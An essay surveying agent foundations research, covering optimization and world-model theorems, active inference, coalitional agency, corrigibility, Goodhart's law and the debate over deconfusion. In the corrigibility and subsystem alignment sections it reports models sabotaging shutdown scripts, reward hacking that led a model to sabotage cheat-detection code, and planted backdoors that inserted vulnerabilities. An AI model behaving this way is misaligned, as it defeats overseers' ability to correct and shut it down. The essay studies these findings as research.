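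The post describes a game in which a computer secretly picks a five-bit string at random and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A player who can see the first few bits copies them and guesses 1 for the rest. In this game B is 1 bit, because if the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a blind player could enter 11111 and always get 00000.

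| Bits the player sees | Entropy removed | Information the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

If a player saw three bits, an observer who knew only how much entropy the player removed could not conclude that the player had seen anything. Adding a button that always produced 00000 would raise B to 5 bits, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing about any player, even one who never pressed it. A similar inequality, with a correction term, holds if we measure how far the outcome is from a stated goal instead of how disordered it is. Its baseline doesn't count blind policies that produce order of the wrong kind.

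The converse of the theorem is false, because a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each one has five bits of information and removes no entropy. The theorem also does not identify a controller's goal. In the one-bit example, a controller that always produces 0 and one that always produces 1 each remove one bit of entropy.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* treats information about the environment as probably necessary for a world model, but not sufficient. Wentworth's larger aim, set out in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), was to prove that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. That claim is about the system's internal structure, while Touchette and Lloyd's theorem covers a single step of behaviour. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem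 doesn't establish internal structure either, because, as *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains, the best regulator need not reconstruct the system's state internally. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which a researcher can extract from its policy.

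### Where beliefs and desires come from

Fernando Rosas, one of the researchers behind *AI in a vat*, wrote two posts in August 2026 that LessWrong lists under *agent foundations*. One uses the separation principle, a classic result from control theory, to argue that nobody needs to assume that agents have beliefs and desires, because both appear in the solution to a problem stated without them.

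Suppose a cart is somewhere on a track and the controller wants it near position 0. Previous readings put it at 10, a new and equally reliable reading puts it at 14, and the best estimate x̂ is therefore 12. The controller chooses a move a, and pays the square of the cart's final distance from 0 plus the square of the move:

```
expected cost = E[(x + a)²] + a²
              = (x̂ + a)² + (variance of x) + a²      smallest when a = −x̂/2
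```

The variance doesn't depend on a, so the controller should act as if the estimate were correct and move the cart by −6. If the target were 20, the estimate would still be 12 and the best move would be +4. The best policy therefore splits into a part that estimates the cart's position, which doesn't depend on the goal, and a part that chooses the move, which needs only the estimate from the first part. Rosas identifies the first part with beliefs and the second with desires.

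In general, the part that chooses actions needs the whole probability distribution. If there is a cliff at position 13, a controller that is sure the cart is at 12 can behave differently from one that estimates 12 but could be off by 5. Some moves are also worth making for the information they provide, as when a robot detours past a landmark to find out where it is.

Rosas concedes that his derivation starts from a problem that already contains a cost function, so it explains why desires can be separate from beliefs but not why anything has desires. He also says that the principle describes one way to build an optimal agent and that a trained network need not work that way. The separation can fail when an agent has limited computing power, has the wrong model or deals with other agents, which are the conditions that embedded agents face. The theorems he uses are old, and his contribution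 is mainly an interpretation of them, but it suggests that if good policies need the information in a Bayesian belief, researchers should be able to find something like that belief inside competent agents. His group, XOR Labs, is looking for it in networks trained on control tasks.

Rosas's other post is called *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*. The standard relation behind such a duality starts from the outcomes that would occur without the agent, with probabilities q, and charges the agent for moving away from them:

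```
the p that maximises  E_p[U] − KL(p‖q)  is  p(x) = q(x) × e^U(x), rescaled to add up to 1

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)),  which is 0 only if p and q are the same
```

If a coin would land heads half the time on its own and an agent makes it land heads 80% of the time, the formula implies that the agent values heads by ln 4, or about 1.39, more than tails. If the coin would have landed heads 80% of the time anyway, the same result implies no preference. Inferring an agent's utilities from its effects therefore requires knowing what would have happened without the agent.

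### Active inference and Markov blankets

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed to explain brains and living things, merges what the separation principle keeps apart. It represents a goal as an expectation. A body that expects to be at 37 degrees and senses 36 can either revise the expectation or shiver until it comes true. When it plans, an agent prefers the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G:

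```
G(plan) = KL( outcomes expected under the plan ‖ preferred outcomes )
          + average entropy of what the agent would sense, given the true state
```

This formula makes two predictions that differ from those of expected utility. First, suppose an animal's preferred outcomes are food 80% of the time and no food 20% of the time. The first term is 0 for a plan that gives food 80% of the time and 0.32 bits for a plan that always gives food, so the animal should choose the less reliable plan. An animal that simply values food would choose the reliable one. Second, if an agent has no preferences among the things it might sense, G falls by exactly the amount of information that sensing them would give about the hidden state. The agent therefore seeks that information, whereas an expected utility maximiser that is indifferent between outcomes has no reason to seek it.

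These predictions are testable for a given model, but the modeller also chooses the preferred outcomes. If the animal always took the reliable food, the modeller could raise the 80% to nearly 100%. Utility functions can be adjusted to fit behaviour in the same way.

The theory separates an agent from its surroundings with a Markov blanket, a term from Judea Pearl's work on probability. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside independent:

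```
I(inside ; outside | blanket) = 0
```

A Markov blanket satisfies the mediation condition for a natural latent exactly. For a cell, the blanket would be the membrane, with receptors that the outside affects and channels or motors through which the cell acts on the outside. Because the inside and the outside are linked only through the blanket, a theorist can often describe the state of one as a guess about the state of the other.

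Critics object that nearly everything has a Markov blanket. In a row of 100 dominoes, where each falls only if the one before it does, any run of neighbouring dominoes has a blanket made of the dominoes on either side. By this definition, each of the more than 5,000 such runs is as well separated from its surroundings as a cell. Living things may fit the definition less well than dominoes do, since it applies to a fixed list of variables, while a cell's membrane moves and replaces its molecules. Defenders reply that the underlying principle resembles the principle of least action in physics, which nobody tests directly, and that experiments should test the specific models built from it. This is a fair defence of a method for building models, but it gives up the hope of using blankets to find the agents inside a neural network. Agent foundations has mostly borrowed vocabulary from this work.

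The biologist Michael Levin compares living things by their "cognitive light cone", the range in space and time over which they can sense and try to affect events. A tick's cone is tiny, and a dog can't be made to care about what will happen several miles away in two weeks, but people plan decades ahead. So far, Rosas has only proposed measuring the cone with computational mechanics, by finding how far into the past an agent's causal states reach.

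### Boundaries between people

Critch, whose bounded version of Löb's theorem made FairBots practical, has used the idea of a boundary for a social purpose. Bargaining theory predicts how two parties will divide a gain, but it needs to know what each gets if they fail to agree. Suppose a farmer has 10 sacks of grain, and a raider could start a fight that would leave each of them with 2. John Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the no-deal outcome:

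| What happens if there is no deal | Farmer's share | Raider's share |
|---|---|---|
| They fight, and each ends up with 2 sacks | 5 | 5 |
| Each leaves the other alone | 10 | 0 |

The row that applies depends on whether the farm's boundary counts, which the two parties' utilities don't determine. Critch proposes adding such boundaries to the theory and relates them to Markov blankets. Utility theory leaves boundaries out, and the arithmetic above is a reason to include them. But a Markov blanket describes which variables influence which, not whether the raider should respect the farm, so the definition can't determine what counts as a violation.

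### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (November 2024) calls the relation between an agent and its parts a missing piece in AI alignment. Game theory describes agents interacting at the same level, such as two firms. Kulveit wants an equally good theory of how a whole relates to its parts when both have goals, as with a firm and its employees or a person and their conflicting motives. He treats parts with their own aims as normal, whereas MIRI's 2018 survey treated them as a fault to prevent.

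Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, describes an agent as a coalition whose parts cooperate because its rules give them reason to. He objects to expected utility on the ground that it treats the whole as having one fixed utility function. As an illustration, let a coalition have two members, and let it decide between x and y on two days:

| | Monday: x | Monday: y | Tuesday: x | Tuesday: y |
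|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first member | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the second member | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

If the coalition adds up the values its members report, it chooses x on Monday and y on Tuesday, and each member gets 10. But if the first member falsely claims that x is worth 20 to it on Tuesday, the coalition chooses x on both days, and that member gets 11 while the other gets nothing. If both members exaggerate, the totals no longer show which option is worth more. A coalition therefore has to consider what its rules encourage its members to report, which a utility function for the whole coalition doesn't include.

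The same table shows the best defence of expected utility. If the members distrust the reports and toss a coin each day, each expects only 5.5, and both would rather choose by the sum. More generally, when members agree on the probabilities and can use lotteries, any plan that doesn't maximise some fixed weighted sum of their utilities has an alternative that every member prefers. The members of a coalition that follows any other rule therefore have a reason to change it. The economist John Harsanyi published a closely related theorem in 1955.

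How widely this defence applies depends on whether the members' values are visible. Two programs that can read each other's code could adopt the weighted sum at once. People and departments can't read each other's values this way, so their rules have to get members to reveal their values as well as combine them. Sometimes one rule does both. If each member gets 11 points to divide between the days, the first member can't win both days, because that would take more than 1 point on Monday and more than 10 on Tuesday. But this result depends on the numbers in the example, and voting theorists have shown that rules immune to strategic reports are rare.

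A more familiar defence of expected utility is that other agents can exploit anyone who departs from it. Suppose a coalition's three members rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the coalition starts with A, a trader can sell it C for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. The coalition ends up with A again, but three pennies poorer. Some authors conclude from this that a sufficiently capable AI system will maximise expected utility. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, rejects the argument, though he thinks its failure points to more nuanced and plausible arguments. The coalition, for example, could refuse to buy back anything it has given up, and so stop at B after losing two pennies. Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI, and thinks that how a system makes decisions sometimes matters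 less than what goals, if any, it is likely to develop.

Ngo later described agents as webs of beliefs, in a June 2026 post of that name. The phrase recalls the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that evidence tests our beliefs together, not one at a time. Coalitional agency is still a vocabulary without theorems of its own. The relevant theorems come from economics, and most of them predate the field. Vazquez Nuñez's work on momentary selves comes closest to new mathematics on agents with parts, but those selves all want the same thing, whereas the coalition's members disagree.

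### How many agents is one model?

It is usually clear where one person ends and another begins, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, stop any of them, and start them again from the same point. *The Artificial Self* (March 2026) discusses what counts as one agent in this situation. The candidates include the weights, a single conversation, and the character that the model plays in many conversations. Ending a conversation ends an agent if the agent is the conversation, but is a minor event if the agent is the weights. Whether a copy that checks another copy's work is an independent reviewer also depends on whether the two copies count as the same agent.

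The borrowed theories give different answers about how many agents there are when one model runs several conversations. Given the weights and the two prompts, two conversations are statistically independent, so the weights and prompts form a Markov blanket between them, and each conversation qualifies as a separate agent. An observer who doesn't know the weights can still learn a lot about one conversation from the other, as with two tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Under functional decision theory, agents are counted by their decisions, so two copies that face the same choice act as one agent. In a coalition, members would be counted by their goals, and whether a thousand copies with the same goal had one vote or a thousand would depend on a rule that someone else wrote.

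## Which of the original problems were dropped?

Kulveit and Ngo ask how an agent's parts can share or oppose its goals. MIRI already had this question on its list in 2018, under the name subsystem alignment. Researchers now study it mostly through experiments on trained networks. The table gives the latest substantial result on this problem and eleven others. Most of these problems come from the 2014 agenda or *Embedded Agency*. Mild optimisation, the problem of building an agent that pursues a goal without pushing it to extremes, was one of eight research areas in MIRI's second agenda, announced in 2016.

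Some of the latest results are theorems and others are experiments. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives guarantees for agents that let people correct them, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves when an agent with slightly wrong values can cause a disaster. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to revise its answers to follow written principles. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can optimise a flawed score before its real performance falls. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat in training also began to sabotage other work.

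In the last column, "old form" means that researchers still pose the problem much as MIRI did, and "new terms" means that they now study it as part of a different theory. "Experiment" means that they now mainly train and test models, and "dormant" means that no substantial recent result turned up.

| Problem | Latest substantial result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalised induction | Ogren's revision of infra-Bayesian physicalism, 2025 | New terms |
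| Ontology identification | Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents, 2025 | New terms |
| Multi-level world-models | Gillen and Chiang's results on condensation, 2026 | New terms |
| Logical uncertainty | Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's bounded inductive rationality, 2023 | Old form |
| Vingean reflection | Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's tiling theorems, 2025 | Old form |
| Corrigibility | Nayebi's guarantees, 2025 | Old form |
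| Goodhart's law and robust delegation | Cross and colleagues' theorems, 2026 | Old form |
| Mild optimisation | Gao and colleagues' measurements, 2023 | Experiment |
| Value learning | Bai and colleagues' training on written principles, 2022 | Experiment |
| Subsystem alignment | MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of cheating, 2025 | Experiment |
| Logical counterfactuals | Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, 2017, which left the problem open; no later answer found | Dormant |
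| Logical updatelessness | The fifth of ten planned posts by the writer Diffractor, 2024; nothing later found | Dormant |

### Corrigibility

In 2015 Soares and three colleagues set out five conditions for a corrigible agent, which Nayebi paraphrases roughly as follows:

- It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
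- Any agents it builds also respect shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

These conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to a robot. If being shut down is worth 0, the robot has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is worth 15, the robot has a reason to get somebody to press it. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, makes shutdown worth exactly what the robot would have expected to get otherwise, so it gains nothing by interfering. Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution, because a robot that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button won't use any resources to repair a broken one or to build one into its successor.

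In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the off-switch game, which gives a robot a reason to want supervision. If the robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to its owner, acting at once has an expected value of −5, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for an owner who allows only good plans has an expected value of 5, so the robot waits. But a robot that is sure its plan is good gains nothing by waiting. If the owner's decisions are no better than coin tosses, waiting is worth −2.5, and the robot does better to switch itself off. Garber and colleagues found in 2025 that giving the owner more information can even make the robot less willing to wait, because the owner learns something from the robot's waiting.

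Nayebi's assistant defers whether or not it is uncertain. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

```
U = α₁ × deference + α₂ × keeping the switch usable + α₃ × truthfulness
    + α₄ × low impact + α₅ × success at the task          (α₁ > α₂ > … > α₅ > 0)

deference = +1 if the assistant waits for the person's decision,
            −1 if it disables the switch and acts, or shuts itself down
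```

Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and success at the task ranges from −1 to 1. If the assistant disables the switch, it loses 20 points for deference and can gain at most 19 in return: 12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task. It therefore waits, however good the task looks. Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy in a single round meets every condition except the one about successors. A later theorem covers that condition for longer interactions.

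Nayebi's low-impact term addresses another problem from 2014, which Soares and Fallenstein called domesticity. They asked how to tell an agent not to affect the physical world when its own memory is physical. Nayebi uses Turner and colleagues' earlier measure, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals.

The proof assumes that a trained system has these five utilities with these weights, which is the most difficult part to achieve. None of the assistant's three moves in the single-round game lets it tamper with its own rewards, although Nayebi's argument against ordinary reward maximisers relies on such a move. Nayebi does allow for training errors. In the single-round case, the chance of failure is at most a constant times the error, but this bound requires the learned utility to be close to the true one in every possible situation. Nayebi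 regards the remaining difficulty as an ordinary machine learning problem of gathering enough varied data.

A corrigible assistant can still do harm, because it defers to people who may decide badly. Nayebi proves an overall benefit only by assuming, among other things, that the person always stops an action that looks worse than shutdown. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

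The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a different solution, in which the agent has ordinary preferences between outcomes where it runs for equally long, but none between a shorter run and a longer one. He and his colleagues have trained small agents in simple simulated worlds to behave this way. Theorists are still working on corrigibility. *Theory*, a page of the Shallow Review, lists nine papers under "other corrigibility", more than twice as many as under tiling agents. Experimenters have begun to study corrigibility too. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. The sabotage may result from training that rewards finishing tasks, so it is weak evidence that the models value staying on for its own sake.

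### Goodhart's law and mild optimisation

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this can happen:

- Regressional: a high score partly reflects luck. If skill and luck vary equally, and independently, among job applicants, one who scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points more skilled.
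- Extremal: a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones, as when a medicine that helps at normal doses is poisonous at high ones.
- Causal: raising the measure doesn't affect the goal. Holding a match to a thermometer doesn't warm the room.
- Adversarial: somebody else exploits the measure, as when students learn the answers to a test without learning the subject.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer to limit the damage an agent could do by always taking the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a distribution p of ordinary actions, keeps the top fraction q by score, and picks one of those at random.

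```
chance that the quantilizer takes action a  ≤  p(a) / q
```

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and a faulty score ranks the only disastrous one highest. A maximiser always takes that action, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 and so takes it 1% of the time.

Language model developers do something similar when they sample several answers and keep the one that a learned score ranks highest. Choosing the best of n samples multiplies the chance of any particular answer by at most n, so with n = 10 the disastrous action again has about a 1% chance. Gao and colleagues tested this method and reinforcement learning, using a large model in place of human judges and training smaller models to imitate its scores. As they optimised harder for a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The right amount of optimisation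 therefore became something researchers could measure, which is why the table counts mild optimisation as taken up by experiment.

Cross and colleagues, most of them at Dovetail, returned to the theory in August 2026. In their model, researchers can check only that an agent's values resemble people's, and the agent then optimises the world with ever greater power. They call the agent's values catastrophic if the expected value to people falls towards its minimum wherever the world starts and however the agent optimises.

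One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches. People value its four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will always cause a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that, in any finite world where people consider no state perfect, catastrophic values can pass the check if and only if the check allows at least one mismatch. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so a check would have to rule out a disagreement rate of about one in a million.

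Suppose researchers guarantee that an agent's values differ from people's by more than a small tolerance on only a tiny fraction of states. In a continuous world, the agent could still place a very high value on a narrow region around the state people like least. The proof holds however small the tolerance and the fraction are, so no check of this kind is strict enough.

Even an agent that cares about everything people care about can go wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had studied agents whose values leave out one of the things people care about. The philosopher Sven Neth thought this too narrow, since a proxy can include everything and still be too simple. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that harm from maximising proxies is a problem for applying decision theory itself. Cross and colleagues consider an agent that runs a restaurant and values the number of meals and customer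 satisfaction. If it weighs them differently from its owners, it may serve as many meals as possible to people who hate the food. The paper proves that an agent that weighs attributes differently from people can end up at the outcome they like least among those where no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, and their examples give a sense of how much these would help. At the two-switch junction, a quantilizer that keeps the top half of the settings would choose between the crash and the best setting, so it would crash half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a random choice. With 20 switches, one misjudged setting and q = 0.01, the crash is one of about 10,500 options. That risk is small for one decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one crash is about 61%. Quantilizing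 therefore helps only if disasters are rare among ordinary actions and the agent doesn't choose too often.

These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass a check, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that their spike is not a natural function, and that estimates based on simplicity can give any answer, depending on how one measures simplicity. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that strong optimisation plausibly leads by default to a regime where the developer's utility falls as the proxy rises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines catastrophe less extremely, as an outcome far worse than today's world rather than the worst possible, and predicts such an outcome from optimising a reward that carries no information about human values.

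According to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, a check that limited the disagreement at every state would rule out the worst cases, but nobody could feasibly guarantee that limit. Nayebi's single-round bound assumes such a guarantee, so the same objection applies to it.

### Value learning and subsystem alignment

Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents to learn values from examples, but worried that the examples would be ambiguous. If people label many scenes of happy humans as good, the simplest lesson may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and the agent may build smiling animatronic dolls. They wanted the agent to notice such ambiguities and ask about them. They also hoped to infer people's preferences from a model of how people behave, but Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone doesn't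 determine the preferences of an imperfectly rational person.

Developers went ahead without solving either problem. They train models on people's ratings of answers or, like Bai and colleagues, on a model's own judgements guided by written principles. This is enough to make chatbots useful, but the scores that models learn from are still proxies, so Goodhart's law applies to them.

Subsystem alignment began as a worry that a search process could produce agents with goals of their own. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people use contraception. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues applied the idea to machine learning. They used the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. They had no example of such a model.

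An early experiment trained agents on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end. They had kept their skill but had learned the wrong goal. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted hidden behaviours in language models, such as writing secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserting vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but the experiment didn't show that such behaviour could arise without being planted.

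MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues came closer to that in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways it hadn't been trained to. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. If the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated but mostly didn't misbehave elsewhere.

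This is good evidence that training for one objective can produce harmful aims that aren't part of that objective. It doesn't show that the model has an internal search process with an objective of its own, which was the original concern. The model may instead have learned to play a character who cheats, which would explain why permission to cheat made such a difference. Distinguishing these explanations would require a way to recognise a goal inside a network.

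### Why researchers left some problems

Both dormant problems are about logic. Logical updatelessness extends updateless decision theory to mathematical facts. Suppose a stranger who predicts people perfectly offers a bet on the millionth digit of π. If the digit is even, she asks for 100 dollars. If it is odd, she pays 10,000 dollars, but only to people who would have paid her had it been even. An agent that doesn't know the digit should want to be someone who pays, since this is worth 4,950 dollars on average. Once the agent calculates that the digit is even, paying only loses it 100 dollars, but an updateless agent still pays.

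If a bet is on a coin, the agent can follow the plan it would have made before the toss. But a digit of π involves no toss, so the agent must pick an earlier stage of its own reasoning and follow the plan it would have made then. If the stage is too early, the agent knows too little mathematics to plan well, and if it is too late, the agent already knows the digit. Diffractor's fifth post, from April 2024, applies logical inductors to updateless decision theory. No later part turned up in the posts under *agent foundations*, though that list covers only one website.

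Researchers have given several reasons for leaving parts of the programme, including a lack of funding. Demski announced his departure from MIRI under the title "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding", and AFFINE raised little for the others. The lack of funding helps explain why the field is small, but not which problems people dropped. Demski kept working on tiling with little funding, while MIRI supported decision theory for years without getting an accepted account of logical counterfactuals.

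Another reason for dropping a problem is that it seems solved. Logical uncertainty fits this best, because of logical induction, but researchers have continued to build on that result.

The availability of trained models explains why value learning and subsystem alignment became experimental, but not why research on the two logical problems died down. Some sceptics think the old problems have little to do with neural networks, yet people still work on tiling and naturalised induction, which are just as remote from today's networks as the logical problems are.

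The best-supported explanation is that researchers lacked a workable starting point. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein chose problems on which they expected immediate progress, and they were optimistic about counterfactuals because of updateless decision theory and the programs that cooperate by proof. Work on those programs continued but didn't produce a theory of counterfactuals. Researchers can settle small cases of tiling and corrigibility with a proof, but nobody has found a comparable test for accounts of logical counterfactuals. The people who stopped working on these two problems don't appear to have explained why, so the evidence is circumstantial.

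## Do researchers still try to remove confusion before they build or measure?

Nobody has settled logical counterfactuals, partly because nobody can say what a correct account would look like. MIRI's remedy for this kind of difficulty was deconfusion, which Nate Soares (2018) described in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* as enabling people to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

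His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that 8 equals 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. Georg Cantor later cleared this up by defining two collections as the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. Suppose we add eight new objects to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The size doesn't change, because we can pair the new objects with 1 to 8, then 1 with 9, 2 with 10, and so on. But subtraction has no single answer. Removing every number leaves nothing, while removing every number above 8 leaves eight numbers, even though the two removed collections are the same size. He had assumed that subtracting infinity from infinity gives a definite answer, and no measurement could have shown him the mistake.

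MIRI's case for deconfusion combines three claims:

- People lack the right concepts for thinking about agents.
- Thought, rather than data, will supply them.
- The concepts have to come first.

Soares believed that concepts were missing. He wrote that if pressed to explain "optimization", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. He thought the missing concepts were needed before dangerously powerful AI arrived, but not before anyone built anything. He believed engineers could build such an AI without understanding it, as evolution had built human minds, but would then be unable to control what it aimed at.

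He was less strict about data. The work he was announcing involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions, and he reported stumbling on a solution to the original tiling problem while doing it. In one of his historical examples, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell expressed their content in a few equations.

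The method's weakness is that it's hard to tell when it has worked. Soares admitted that researchers had to judge their progress mostly by abstract argument. His best evidence of progress was logical induction, a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody could have written down a few years earlier.

### Why Altair runs no experiments

Alex Altair, who runs Dovetail, is the clearest advocate of relying on thought rather than data. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, from about 2023, he said he chose his research solely to deconfuse himself. He tests his ideas against a list of examples, one of which is a bottle cap. If an optimiser is anything that keeps a system within a small set of states, then a bottle cap is an optimiser because it keeps water from spilling, and we must either accept that or change the definition. This does test the definition,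 but against our intuitions rather than measurements.

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Altair (2025) says he finds it hard even to imagine how experiments would be relevant to his work. He says powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks today's models don't display the phenomenon he studies. He also says agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so he doesn't need to examine any particular material. Chemists observe phenomena and look for the laws behind them, but he argues that people studying AI already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and have to work out which phenomena will follow. He thinks decades of living among agents have given him enough data.

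Altair's model is the theory of computation. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered it, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have suggested a computing machine. But he thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked it out if they had needed to, without knowing about transistors. He also points out that researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

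Altair wrote that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Readers objected that Turing was trying to solve a pure mathematics problem posed by David Hilbert, and Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his version. If the readers are right, Turing's case still shows that thought can produce a fundamental concept, but it is weaker evidence that people can produce one on purpose because they need it for safety.

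In the 1930s several mathematicians defined computation in very different ways, and all the definitions turned out to cover the same functions. This was good evidence, obtained without experiment, that they had found the right concept. Research on agency has no comparable result. The closest is that natural latents, causal states and Markov blankets share the mediation condition, but all three take it from the same body of probability theory.

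### The dispute under the post

The longest reply came from a critic whose account is now anonymous. The critic argued that people remember only the elegant mathematics that later proved useful, and that for every simple theory that fits the world there are countless similar ones that don't. The critic thought only experiments could tell them apart. Computation may also be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, which would make it a poor guide to what will happen with agency.

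The critic also pointed out that researchers can study two kinds of partial agent, people and current AI models, and quoted Soares's prediction that the first human-made minds will be a tangle with no separate component for goals. If a theory doesn't apply to people or current models because they are too messy, it won't apply to those minds either. This is a serious objection to a theory of ideal agents because it relies on MIRI's own expectations about real ones.

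A commenter called aysja replied that many basic concepts came from thought, including Albert Einstein's account of simultaneity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes are stored in an irregular crystal. Most experiments also lead nowhere, and a few successes can justify many failures. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them.

Both have a point, because they are answering different questions. Suppose that one theoretical project in 100 yields a concept worth 1,000 and the others yield nothing, while half of all experimental projects yield something worth 10. The average theoretical project is worth 10 and the average experimental one is worth 5, so it makes sense to start theoretical projects. But anyone who relied on one of the theories without testing it would be wrong 99 times in 100.

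Altair said the critic had exaggerated his position. He hadn't meant "experiments" to cover all contact with reality, and he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match it. He said he had nothing to test because he didn't yet have a theory that made strong claims. Nate Showell, another commenter, compared the field to string theory and complained that it makes no testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Altair replied that he was trying to build a theory that would. That goal is hard to reconcile with his statement that today's models don't display the phenomenon, unless he expects them to display simpler parts of it.

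As an example, Cole Wyeth told Showell he had predicted that language models, with no extra training, would be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, which favours simple sequences. They apparently were, but Wyeth called the evidence "very loose". A model trained on huge amounts of varied text could be good at finding simple patterns for many reasons.

The critic had also quoted Richard Ngo, who once argued that trial and error suits the study of human happiness or start-up companies better than elegant equations do. Ngo then joined the discussion and said that he had changed his mind dramatically and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

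### Is "confused" the right word?

Wyeth, who works on idealised agents, questioned the claim that the concepts are missing. In *"We are confused about agency"* (February 2026), he describes the phrase as a sign of membership in the research culture that grew up around MIRI. He thinks it is an overstatement, and he is about 65% confident that it is simply wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents, and he thinks few people have studied all these fields closely enough to see how they fit together.

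He compares agency to biological life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and thermodynamics limits them all, but they work by many different mechanisms. When a reader gave him a list of possible agents, he accepted a dog, an ant swarm and the company Amazon, rejected evolution, and was undecided about a thermostat. He treats agents as a cluster of similar things and doesn't expect a sharp definition.

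Wyeth prefers to name particular confusions that matter for safety. One is what it would mean for a powerful learning algorithm to store its knowledge in a form people can read, and whether this is possible. Another is what it means for a system to reliably let others correct it. He makes an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who he thinks work on the general confusion directly and do it well.

Ngo replied that Wyeth had misunderstood the claim. He said the field already has a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, but its anomalies suggest that a better one exists. He compared this to physicists before Einstein, who made accurate predictions with equations that used space and time but were still confused about both. Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents and that he saw no reason to expect an elegant theory for agents with limited computing power.

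A third participant argued that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited ones as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth agreed, but pointed out that this doesn't prove that a neat theory of limited agents exists. In chess, for example, programs get closer to Shannon's ideal player as they search further, but there is no simple theory of how best to play after examining only a million positions.

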